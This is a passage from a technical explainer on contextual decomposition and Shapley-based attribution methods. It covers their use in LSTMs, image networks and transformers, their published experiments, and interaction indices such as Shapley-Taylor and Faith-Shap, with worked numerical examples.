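The first line contains five of the 15 terms and the second contains the other ten, with some terms combined. Together they add up to cₜ.

### From the cell state to the hidden state

The new cell state still has to pass through tanh and the output gate. The method splits the tanh between βᶜₜ and γᶜₜ with the two-input rule above. It then multiplies both shares by the whole output gate, without dividing the gate itself:

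βₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(βᶜₜ)

γₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(γᶜₜ)

To complete the numerical example, suppose the old cell state was 0.7, of which 0.5 was relevant. Suppose also that the forget gate is 0.9, of which 0.6 comes from the phrase and 0.3 from the rest. The network carries over 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The relevant part of this is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the remainder is 0.33. Adding the 0.15 and 0.06 from the input gate's product gives a cell state of 0.84, with a relevant part of 0.45 and a remainder of 0.39.

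Next, contextual decomposition splits tanh(0.84) = 0.686 into 0.368 and 0.318. If the output gate is 0.5, the new hidden state is 0.343, with a relevant part of 0.184 and a remainder of 0.159. These two parts enter the gates at the next step, and the process repeats. In a network with several layers, each part also feeds the corresponding part in the layer above, as Jumelet and colleagues describe.

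### Words outside the phrase

The update is the same when the current word is outside the phrase, except that the word's contribution belongs to R instead of P.

The relevant part is zero until the phrase begins, because every term in its update needs a share from the phrase or an earlier relevant part. After the phrase ends, no new word enters the relevant part, but it still passes through the forget gate at each step and influences later gates and candidates through the hidden state. The score depends on what is left after the last word of the text, so an early phrase's contribution must persist through many of these updates.

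Other words can reduce how much of a phrase's contribution the network keeps, but contextual decomposition assigns most of that reduction to the remainder. Suppose the phrase has contributed 1.0 to one entry of the cell state. The bias contributes 0.8 to the forget gate for that entry, and a later word such as "but" contributes −0.7, so the gate is 0.1 and the network keeps 0.1. Contextual decomposition leaves 0.8 in the relevant part and puts −0.7 in the remainder. A phrase can therefore keep a high score in a review where later words cancel most of its effect.

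(Readers who want to implement the method should know that its general formula, in the paper's appendix, appears to contain a misprint. In the line for the forget gate's remainder, the current word's contribution carries the condition "t > q, t < r", which holds inside the phrase. It should be t < q or t > r, meaning before or after the phrase. With the printed condition, the formula would count some words of the phrase twice and leave out the effect of outside words on the relevant part, so the two parts wouldn't add up to the cell state. The line for the remainder of the input gate's product has the right condition, but also a stray bias term.)

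### What is exact

Several steps are identities that hold for any network and any text. Matrix multiplication distributes over the two parts of the hidden state, expanding a product of sums doesn't change its value, and the terms of the cell state add up to the cell state however we group them. The shares of an activation also add up exactly to the activation, provided we include the sigmoid's value of ½ at zero. As a result, βₜ + γₜ always equals the network's hidden state.

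Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, checked this for their language models and found an average relative error of less than 0.00001 in the class scores. This check is a good way to find bugs in an implementation, but it doesn't show whether the phrase received the right amount. Moving half of the relevant part into the remainder at the end would leave the total just as accurate.

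Saphra and Lopez point out that changing the words outside the phrase can change the relevant part, even though the remainder is supposed to contain their influence. In tanh(2 − 1), the phrase's share depended on the −1, and the same rule applies in every gate, in the candidate and in the final tanh. Other words also change the output gate, which multiplies the relevant part. "From the phrase alone" therefore describes how the method sorts the products between gates, and the relevant part isn't what the network would compute if the phrase were the whole text.

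The method also treats interactions between the phrase and other words differently depending on where they occur. Inside an activation function, the averaging divides their joint effect between the two parts, but in a product of gates, the whole mixed term goes to the remainder. Only the averaging is a Shapley calculation, so the final score is not the phrase's Shapley value for the whole network.

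### What could have been done otherwise

Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first because they "saw improvements", and they left the output gate whole because dividing it did not improve the scores. They give no figures for either observation. These may be good practical reasons for the two choices, but the algebra would also allow the alternatives.

Jumelet and colleagues object to putting the bias first, because its share is then σ(b) or tanh(b) however large the other inputs are, which tends to give it too much credit. They instead let the bias take any position in the order. In the earlier example, with a bias of 2 and a phrase input of 1, this raises the phrase's share from 0.072 to 0.151. The bias gets 0.301, and the sigmoid's ½ is left over as a constant that still has to be assigned.

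The position of the bias can change the results a lot. Jumelet and colleagues studied how a language model chooses between singular and plural verbs, and in one test they used only the subject's relevant part, without any products that involved a bias. With the same network and the same simple sentences with a singular subject, the correct verb form got the higher score 7.7% of the time with the bias first and 69.7% of the time with the bias in any position. The researchers discovered this effect only after reviewers had seen their paper, and although the numbers changed, their general conclusions held.

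They also divide the output gate, and so treat the gates more uniformly than Murdoch and colleagues, who put other words' influence on the forget gate into the remainder but let those words rescale the relevant part through the output gate.

Another choice is where to assign the product of two biases. During the phrase, the adapted code assigns it to the relevant part, as do Jumelet and colleagues, while the published equations assign it to the remainder. The code's rule has the advantage that a phrase consisting of the whole text gets the whole hidden state, whereas the published rule leaves some of it in the remainder even though there are no other words. But the code's rule can give a nonzero score to a word whose vector is all zeros. The published rule gives such a word zero, which seems right because the word adds nothing to any gate.

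Two implementations of contextual decomposition can return different scores if they group the inputs differently before splitting an activation. The published equations give the current word and the earlier part of the phrase separate shares, while the code adds them together first. Suppose that the 2 in tanh(2 − 1) consists of 1 from the current word and 1 from earlier words in the phrase. Averaging over the orders of three separate inputs (1, 1 and −1) gives the phrase a total of 1.337, while adding the two 1s first gives it 1.244.

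The most important choice is where to assign the mixed terms. Jumelet and colleagues argue that assigning all of them to the remainder loses relevant information. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends on "boys", but the words in between affect the gates that determine when this information reaches the output. Jumelet and colleagues therefore count a mixed term as relevant if its content comes from the phrase and its gate share comes from other words, and leave it in the remainder if the sources are reversed.

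In the product (0.3 + 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.2), this moves the 0.20 into the relevant part, raising it from 0.15 to 0.35 and lowering the remainder from 0.06 to −0.14. In the example with "but", it reduces the relevant part from 0.8 to 0.1, the amount the network kept. The original rule suits a user who wants to know what a phrase contributed before other words modified it. Jumelet and colleagues' rule is better for following the phrase's information through the network to a later prediction.

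## What has contextual decomposition shown, in LSTMs and in transformers?

In 2018, Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on two LSTMs that classified reviews as positive or negative. Murdoch, Yu and other researchers have since extended it to image classifiers, language models and transformers. Researchers first checked whether the scores matched people's reading of a text, but in later tests they switch off parts of the network and observe the effect.

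### The 2018 experiments

The first LSTM classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has sentiment labels for each review and for the phrases in it. It reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression based only on which words occur. The second LSTM was trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews and misclassified 4.6% of test reviews, compared with 5.7% for a logistic regression on short word sequences.

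Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with gradient times input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and cell decomposition, Murdoch and Szlam's earlier method for LSTMs. Integrated gradients was hard to set up. They experimented at length with baselines before settling on a string of full stops, and the method still produced unusable scores for about 6% of the Yelp reviews, which they excluded.

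| Method | Word correlation, film reviews | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

Both word columns give the correlation between each method's scores for single words and the coefficients of the logistic regression. Contextual decomposition did slightly better than integrated gradients on the film reviews, but cell decomposition did better than contextual decomposition on Yelp.

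The last column comes from film reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment is the opposite of the whole review's. In one example, the reviewer finds an actress easy to love and then complains about her choices. A good method should give the positive phrases higher scores than the negative ones. The separation is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two distributions of scores. A value of 0.74 means that, at the best cutoff, the share of positive phrases scoring above it is 74 percentage points higher than the share of negative phrases.

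Contextual decomposition outperformed the other methods more clearly here. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones.

The phrase "used to be my favorite" shows where the difference comes from. Deleting "favorite" doesn't make the phrase more negative, so leave-one-out doesn't give the word a positive score. Contextual decomposition assigns the products that mix "favorite" with "used to be" to the remainder, so most of the reversal doesn't lower the score of "favorite". Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp data for other short phrases in which one part has strongly opposite sentiment to the whole. The four older methods gave the positive and negative parts nearly identical score distributions, while contextual decomposition clearly separated them.

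### Interactions and negation

Because contextual decomposition scores whole phrases, we can measure what two parts of a phrase do together:

interaction of A and B = score of A and B as one phrase − score of A − score of B

For example, if "not" scores −0.5, "bad" scores −2 and "not bad" scores +1, the interaction is +3.5. Methods that score a phrase by adding up its words' scores always give an interaction of zero. Of the four older methods, only leave-one-out can give a nonzero interaction.

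Murdoch and colleagues used this score to look for negation. They searched the film data for phrases of fewer than ten words that start with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". The interactions of the positive and negative examples formed clearly distinct groups, both near the extremes of all the interactions in short phrases. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero. The distinct groups suggest that the LSTM had learned to reverse the sentiment of a negated phrase, rather than only that "not" is a slightly negative word. Murdoch and colleagues plotted the distributions but didn't measure how often the method gets a negation wrong.

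### The wrong yardstick

Murdoch and colleagues justify the word test by saying that people generally treat logistic regression coefficients as a "gold standard" for interpretability. But those coefficients explain the logistic regression, not the LSTM. A method that ignored the LSTM and printed the regression's coefficients would get a correlation of 1. The LSTM is also more accurate than the regression, so it must do something different, and a faithful explanation of it should sometimes disagree with the coefficients.

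The phrase labels have a similar weakness, because they record human readers' judgments. If the LSTM processes a phrase incorrectly, a faithful score should reflect the mistake, but the test counts that score as the explanation method's error.

It is also unclear whether the older methods were wrong about "favorite". *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes how removing "interesting" from a sentence with "not interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score. That score correctly reflects the effect of removing the word, but not the sentiment the network assigns to it before "not" reverses it.

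The tests are still some evidence for contextual decomposition. It computes its scores from the LSTM's states and weights without using the phrase labels, so it would be unlikely to separate the phrases this well unless it picked up something the network had learned. But the tests can't show that the scores are the right size.

### Image networks and hierarchies

In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended contextual decomposition to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Their first version reused the LSTM rules but worked poorly on deep networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they changed two of the rules.

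The first change is to divide each layer's bias between the relevant part and the remainder in proportion to their absolute sizes. If a layer's weights turn the two parts into 3 and −1, and the bias is 2, the relevant part gets 1.5 of the bias and becomes 4.5. The remainder gets 0.5 and becomes −0.5.

The other change is to how the method splits the output of a ReLU, an activation function that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The new relevant part is the ReLU of the old relevant part alone, and the new remainder is the rest of the output. For a relevant part of 2 and a remainder of −3, the neuron outputs 0, and the rule splits this into 2 and −2. Averaging over both orders, as in the LSTM version, would give 1 and −1. A group of pixels can therefore get a lot of credit at a neuron even when the rest of the image brings that neuron's output to 0.

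With scores for any group of features, somebody still has to decide which groups to look at. Singh and colleagues' agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) builds a hierarchy automatically. It starts with the highest-scoring single features and extends them by one neighbouring word or image patch at a time, giving priority to the extensions that raise the score most. (Singh and colleagues call this rise an interaction score, but it also includes whatever the added word contributes by itself.)

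The hierarchy can help locate a mistake. In one film review that the LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a long phrase about the rest of the film as negative. The score became wrong only when the two phrases were combined. In a photograph that an image classifier labelled "puck", the player's skates also contributed to the prediction, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate skates with pucks.

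Singh and colleagues then tested the explanations on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. The students saw explanations from a normal network and from a copy with some of its weights shuffled, and had to pick the more accurate network. On film reviews, they did better than chance only with ACD and plain contextual decomposition, which did not differ significantly from each other. On ImageNet, they did better than chance only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

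The students also ranked the explanations by how much they inspired trust, and ACD came first by a significant margin on both datasets. But the accurate network had classified every example in this part of the study correctly, so the ranking doesn't measure whether ACD would also make people trust a wrong prediction.

Singh and colleagues also tested the hierarchy on handwritten digits. They made small adversarial changes to the images, designed to fool the network, and checked whether the pixels still joined the hierarchy in the same order. The correlation between the old and new orders ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 across five types of attack. When they built the hierarchy from occlusion scores instead, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. They take this as a sign that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of an image. But a successful attack changes the prediction, so an explanation that stays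 almost the same may leave out the reason for the change.

### Removing the influence of context

Jin and colleagues object that neither version scores a phrase independently of the words around it. Those words affect the phrase's share of each activation function in the LSTM version and its share of each bias in Singh and colleagues' version. This is a problem for interaction scores, because if the score of "interesting" already includes some of the effect of "not", subtracting it from the score of "not interesting" no longer isolates what the two words do together.

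Their solution is to average over many contexts. For a phrase in a sentence, they replace the neighbouring words with samples from a language model and compute

importance = average over sampled contexts of (output with the phrase − output with the phrase masked)

To measure the importance of "very" in "The film is very interesting", for example, the Sampling and Occlusion algorithm varies the words next to it and averages how much masking "very" changes the model's prediction. This requires only the model's outputs. The Sampling and Contextual Decomposition algorithm instead averages over the varied neighboring words at each activation function inside the network.

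In the earlier tanh example, the phrase contributed 2 to the tanh's input, and contextual decomposition gave it a share of 1.244, 0.964 or 0.599, depending on whether the other words contributed −1, 0 or +1. The sampling version instead averages tanh(2 + γ) − tanh(γ) over the possible values of γ, the other words' contribution. If the three values are equally likely, the phrase gets about 0.91 in every context.

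Jin and colleagues report that both algorithms did better than earlier hierarchical methods in automatic tests and human ratings. They tested the algorithms on LSTMs and BERT, a transformer, for sentiment analysis and identifying relations in text. The scores still depend on any words outside the sampled neighbourhood and on the language model that generates the samples.

Whether a score should be independent of context depends on its purpose. The 0.91 is better for learning what a phrase usually does in a network, and it gives a cleaner basis for interaction scores. But the prediction we want to explain came from one particular context, and the phrase's effect there can be far from its average effect over made-up sentences.

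### Defaults in a language model

Grammar tests often have a definite right answer, unlike sentiment tests, which rely on human judgement. Jumelet and colleagues studied an LSTM trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They tested it on sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The boys near the car greet". They compared the singular and plural verb forms by their full scores, then by only the part of each score due to the subject, and finally by only the part due to the network's biases and initial state. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scored higher.

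| Subject | Noun in between | Full model | Subject only | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The biases alone almost always favour a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to a singular verb and predicts a plural one when a plural subject provides evidence for it. Word frequency doesn't explain this default, because the plural verbs in these tests occurred over five times as often in the training text as the singular ones.

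The singular default also appeared when the bias always came first in the order. The biases alone then gave the correct form in 100% of singular cases and at most 0.5% of plural cases.

They found a similar default for gender. In sentences about two people, such as "The monk liked the nun, because…", they checked whether the model preferred "he" or "she" as the next word. It preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences when both people were unambiguously female, but in 84.6% when both had stereotypically female jobs. The decomposition traced much of this preference to the model's bias terms, whose contribution would be missed by an attribution that divides a prediction only among the words. Stereotypically male jobs also pushed the model towards "he", while stereotypically female jobs didn't push it towards "she".

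### How strongly words depend on each other

Saphra and Lopez turned the interaction score into a measure of how much two words rely on each other inside an LSTM. For two sets of words A and B, they compute

DI(A, B) = ‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

where h_A, h_B and h_AB are the relevant parts of the hidden state for A, for B and for both together, and the bars give the length of a vector. This decompositional interdependence (DI) is 0 if the two contributions simply add up.

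In an English language model, DI was generally higher for words closer together in the sentence's grammatical structure, even among pairs the same number of words apart. The LSTM receives no information about grammar, so this pattern suggests that it learned some grammatical structure. But DI depends entirely on how contextual decomposition separates a word's own contribution from its interactions, and Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that errors in this separation are crucial for their measure.

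They also trained LSTMs on sequences of random symbols in which one symbol was always followed a few steps later by another, as "either" is followed by "or". In one version, the sequences between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere in the data. A network trained on this version failed to predict the second symbol when the sequence in between was new, as if it had never learned the rule.

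But when Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, they found that it did predict the closing symbol. They also found that this network had learned the connection faster than one trained on unfamiliar sequences. They attribute the failure to a strong dependence between the opening symbol and the familiar sequences. The method was useful here because the predictions alone suggested the opposite conclusion.

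### Training a network with the scores

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used the scores to change what a network learns. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ × sum of |score of a feature group − target score|

The user chooses the groups and targets, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because contextual decomposition computes its scores during an ordinary forward pass, CDEP uses less memory than a penalty on the network's gradients and avoids taking gradients of gradients.

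Rieger and colleagues' main example is a dataset of 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. Around half of the benign images show colourful patches next to the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". They identified the patches by colour and gave them a target score of zero.

On test images without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions the network detects with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct. Removing the images with patches from the training data gave 0.59, so CDEP's advantage over this simpler method was small. A gradient penalty did much worse, at 0.46, but Rieger and colleagues had to run it with small batches because it used so much memory.

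*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), an outside comparison, was less favourable to CDEP. It tested the method on images with decoys, which are misleading cues added to the training data. CDEP raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 97.1% on handwritten digits and from 58.3% to 76.7% on a harder decoy dataset, but the gradient penalty did better on both, with 98.8% and 89.4%. On skin lesions without patches, ordinary training reached 88.4% and CDEP 87.9%.

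Accuracy can hide an improvement on a rare class such as malignant lesions, so this last result doesn't directly contradict Rieger and colleagues. But the comparison undermines their suggestion that gradient penalties hinder learning. The gains on decoys also give the scores some support, because penalizing scores unrelated to the decoys would be unlikely to reduce the network's reliance on the decoys.

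### Rules for attention

Contextual decomposition needs separate rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a rival to CDEP, argues that this could make the method difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks. Attention is the central operation in transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

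An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can use, which gives one attention score per position. BERT models can use the whole text, while GPT models can use only the current and earlier positions. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors from those positions.

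Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, provide rules for these steps. They call their version CD-T, and it works as follows:

1. Split the queries, keys and values into relevant parts and remainders, dividing the biases as Singh and colleagues do.
2. Compute the relevant attention scores from the relevant queries and the relevant keys only.
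3. Apply softmax to the relevant scores to get the relevant weights. The remainder is the difference between the full weights and the relevant weights.
4. Multiply the relevant weights by the relevant values and add up the results to get the relevant output. The remainder is whatever is left of the full output.

The parts always add up to the head's actual output, but the third step can make the relevant part larger than that output. Suppose a head can use two positions, with relevant scores of (1, 0) and full scores of (1, 2). Softmax turns the relevant scores into weights of (0.73, 0.27) and the full scores into weights of (0.27, 0.73). If the values at the two positions are 1 and 0, and both are entirely relevant, the head outputs 0.27. CD-T splits this into a relevant part of 0.73 and a remainder of −0.46.

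A relevant score of zero can also mislead, because softmax turns a row of zeros into equal weights. Suppose we want to know how information from one position reaches another through an attention head. The query at the second position doesn't depend on the first, so all its relevant scores are zero. If the head can attend to 100 positions, the published rules then count 1% of the first position's relevant value, whether the head gives that position 99% of its attention or almost none.

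Jin and colleagues avoided splitting the softmax when they applied their method to BERT. If we keep the full weights, the relevant part in the first example is 0.27, and in the second it follows the head's real attention. But a phrase then gets no credit for changing where the head attends. The same question of credit came up in the LSTM version for words that change a gate, and it has no uniquely correct answer in either network.

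### From input words to attention heads

Hsu and colleagues also extended the method to assign credit to components inside the network. The relevant part starts as the word vectors of a phrase in the original method, but in CD-T it can start at any component. For an attention head, they subtract the head's average output over a reference set of texts from its output on the current text. The difference is the relevant part and the average is the remainder. CD-T then carries both parts forward to the model's output or to another head.

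The reference set acts as a baseline, so it affects the scores. For a task about names, Hsu and colleagues used texts with randomly chosen names, so that the average contains the sentence structure and the relevant part contains the information about particular names.

Attribution to words identifies the parts of a text that affected a prediction, while attribution to heads identifies the parts of the network that computed it. Head scores don't show which words a head responded to or how it processed them, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a head's role takes further analysis. The scores also don't divide the prediction among the heads, because an early head can affect the output through a later one, and both scores then include the same effect.

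CD-T is designed to find circuits, small sets of components that account for a network's behaviour on one task. It scores every attention head for its effect on the output, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then looks for earlier heads that affect those. It removes unnecessary heads and stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

They tested it on three tasks for which other researchers had already found circuits by hand:

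- **Indirect object identification.** GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to…" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than.** GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about an event that began in a given year with a later year.
- **Docstring completion.** A four-layer model has to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

CD-T's ROC AUC averaged 97% across the tasks, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen head from a manual circuit above one from outside it about 97% of the time. CD-T took seconds to run. ACDC, an earlier method that replaces activations and checks how the output changes, often took hours and was no more accurate. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate those replacements, also took seconds but was slightly less accurate than CD-T on two of the three tasks.

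The people who found the manual circuits could have missed something, so those circuits are an imperfect standard, like the logistic regression coefficients in 2018. Hsu and colleagues therefore also measured faithfulness by replacing the outputs of all heads outside a circuit with uninformative ones and calculating how much of the full model's performance remained. This is better evidence than agreement with earlier analyses because it tests what the network does.

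On all three tasks, CD-T matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than edge attribution patching. The manual circuits still did better than either method's circuits of the same size. (The abstract describes CD-T's circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones. The test actually measures how often a circuit beats random ones, and CD-T's circuits beat at least 80% of those containing up to about 60% of the model.)

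A circuit can do well on a task's performance measure and still often give the wrong answer. For docstring completion, the measure is the correct variable name's score minus the highest score among the alternatives. On examples that the full model always got right, CD-T's circuit averaged 3.24, close to the full model's 3.66, but chose the correct name only 57% of the time. An extended version of the manual circuit chose it 66% of the time.

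When CD-T scores one head's effect on another, it measures the size of the effect and ignores its direction. This helps it find heads that work against the correct answer, which the other methods often missed, but the user can't tell from the score which heads these are. Hsu and colleagues also had to tune some choices by hand, such as how many heads to keep at each step. Their circuits contain only attention heads, so the tests don't show how well CD-T would identify important components in a transformer's other layers. They also don't show how well it would work in models much larger than GPT-2 small.

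## What happens to credit that belongs to several features together?

SHAP divides the credit for each interaction among the features involved, so its scores add up to the prediction. Contextual decomposition scores a phrase and puts any interaction between the phrase and the words outside it into a remainder. The phrase's score and the remainder add up to the network's output, but the scores of separate words usually don't.

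### Two ways to divide one product

The gate product from the LSTM example, (0.3 + 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.21, shows the difference. Suppose 0.3 and 0.5 come from word A, and 0.4 and −0.2 come from word B.

Contextual decomposition gives A a score of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and, in a separate pass, gives B a score of 0.4 × −0.2 = −0.08. These add up to 0.07, but the total is 0.21. The other 0.14 comes from the two products that mix A with B, which go to the remainder in both passes, so neither word gets it. If the user scores A and B together as one phrase, the phrase gets the full 0.21, and subtracting the two separate scores leaves 0.14 as the interaction.

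To compute the Shapley value, we treat the words A and B as players and set an absent word's terms to zero. A adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.29 if it comes second, for an average of 0.22. B adds −0.08 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes second, for an average of −0.01. Each word therefore gets its own contribution plus half of the 0.14 that they contribute together.

This comparison is only an illustration. In practice, SHAP masks words and runs the whole network, and contextual decomposition applies its rules at every step, including an averaging rule inside each activation function.

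The equal split holds for groups of any size. Every value function is a sum of terms, one for each group of features, and a term counts only when its whole group is present. If α_T is the size of the term for group T, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ over all groups T that contain i of α_T / |T|

Fumagalli and colleagues use this formula, which goes back to John Harsanyi's work in 1963. It implies that the SHAP values of the words in a phrase add up to the phrase's own contribution plus a share of every interaction between the phrase and other words. Treating the phrase as a single feature doesn't avoid this, because SHAP still divides those interactions between the phrase and its context.

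SHAP therefore suits a user who wants to account for the whole prediction, but it can hide what a word contributes on its own. In the example, B's own contribution is clearly negative, but its Shapley value is almost zero.

### What one score per feature hides

Suppose three spam filters score an email that contains the words "free" and "prize":

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
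| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with "free" only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Output with "prize" only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Output with both words | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **SHAP value of "free"** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **SHAP value of "prize"** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | +4 | −4 |

The three filters have the same SHAP values but work differently. The first adds the two words' effects. In the second, the words reinforce each other, and "prize" does nothing without "free". In the third, the words are partly redundant. If the sender deletes "prize", the score falls by 2 in the first filter, by 4 in the second and not at all in the third.

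The SHAP values agree because they depend only on the odd part of the value function, which is the same for all three filters.

SHAP loses more information as the number of features grows. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, each of which can have a different output, but SHAP reports only ten scores and a base value.

### Scores for pairs

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair of features its own score. For features i and j among n features, it is

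I(i, j) = Σ over all S without i and j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

The last bracket measures how much more i adds to the output when j is present than when it is missing. The index averages this difference over the sets of other features that could be present, with the weights the Shapley value would use if i and j were a single player. The index also equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always missing.

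In the COVID-19 example, the bracket for the fever and the positive swab is 99 − 20 − 96 + 10 = −7 if the analyst doesn't know about the cough, and 98 − 15 − 93 + 5 = −5 if the analyst knows there is no cough. Each case has a weight of ½, so the index is −6. On average, the fever adds 6 percentage points less once the analyst knows the swab result, because the two facts are partly redundant.

The choice of value function also affects interaction scores. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, which always equals x₁ in the data. The interaction between the features is 1 − 1 − ½ + ½ = 0 under the marginal rule, but 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½ under the conditional rule, although the model uses only one feature. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the same point about the Shapley-Taylor index, another interaction score,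 which can also credit an ignored feature under the conditional rule.

### Interactions among three or more features

Several methods score each individual feature and each pair. With only two features, the methods whose scores add up to the prediction agree. In the gate product, they give 0.15 to A, −0.08 to B and 0.14 to the pair, the same as contextual decomposition. The Shapley interaction index also gives the pair 0.14, but it gives A and B their Shapley values, 0.22 and −0.01. With more features, the scores must also account for the effects of larger groups, and the methods differ in how they assign those effects.

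Suppose a fraud detector adds 12 points if a payment is large, foreign and made at night, and adds nothing if any of the three is missing. The methods divide the 12 points as follows:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4 | none | 12 |
| Shapley interaction index | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| SHAP interaction values for trees | −2 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 4 | 12 |
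| Faith-Shap | −2 | 6 | 12 |

All these methods satisfy versions of linearity (called additivity for the Shapley value), symmetry and the null player axiom. They differ in which other conditions they satisfy.

**The Shapley interaction index** reduces to the Shapley value for single features. It also satisfies a recursive condition linking a group's score to the scores of smaller groups when one feature is always present or always missing. But Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar point out in *Faith-Shap* (2022) that it does not satisfy efficiency, so the scores no longer add up to the prediction. In this example, the scores include the same 12 points several times.

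**SHAP interaction values**, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree models, add up to the total again. The method splits each pair's index into two equal entries, one for each feature in the pair, then subtracts a feature's entries from its SHAP value to get its main effect. The large payment's main effect is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. A large payment on its own has no effect, but a user could read the −2 as evidence that large payments lower the fraud score.

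**The Shapley-Taylor index** avoids this problem. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal define it in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) as an average over random orders of the features. If the user limits groups to pairs, a single feature's score is its effect on its own, and a pair's score in each order is the interaction given the features that come before both members. For the fraud detector, the last two features in each order get all 12 points as a pair, so each pair averages 4. The index satisfies efficiency and interaction distribution. *Technical Note* (2020) gives the full statement of interaction distribution, which is that a pure interaction of a large group must not give credit to any smaller group below the maximum size the user has chosen.

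The scores for single features are therefore easy to interpret, but the scores for pairs also include the effects of all larger groups. Each pair of fraud signals gets 4 points even though no pair has any effect without the third signal.

**Faith-Shap** chooses scores that together predict the model's output for every coalition as closely as possible. It fits them by regression with the same weights as Kernel SHAP, but adds terms for interactions, and it also satisfies efficiency. For the fraud detector, its predictions are −2 with one signal, 2 with two and 12 with all three. Its squared errors sum to 24, compared with 48 for Shapley-Taylor. But it does not satisfy interaction distribution, so single features get negative scores here, as they do with the SHAP interaction values for trees.

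(The two methods differ with larger groups. If the 12 points required four signals, each pair would get 4 from the SHAP interaction values and 3.6 from Faith-Shap.)

*Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) prefers Shapley-Taylor because it cleanly separates the parts of a function that has only a main effect and two pairwise interactions. But SHAP interaction values recover the same parts of such a function, except that they list each interaction as two halves. Users have a reason to choose between the two methods only when three or more features interact.

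### Finding a few interactions among hundreds of words

Scoring every group soon becomes impractical. A text of 500 words has 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each involves few features.

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, describes the value function with the same Fourier terms as OddSHAP. Each group of features has one term, and the term's coefficient states how strongly it affects the output. SPEX looks for the large coefficients in three steps:

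1. It combines eight random patterns in every possible way to make 256 masks, runs the model on them and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which mixes the coefficients of a huge number of groups. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. To find out which group that coefficient belongs to, it picks a set of features, switches them in every mask, so that present features become missing and missing ones present, and repeats step 1. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features. After enough repetitions with different sets, the pattern of signs identifies the group.
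3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from all the sums, which can leave a single large coefficient in others, and continues until it finds no more.

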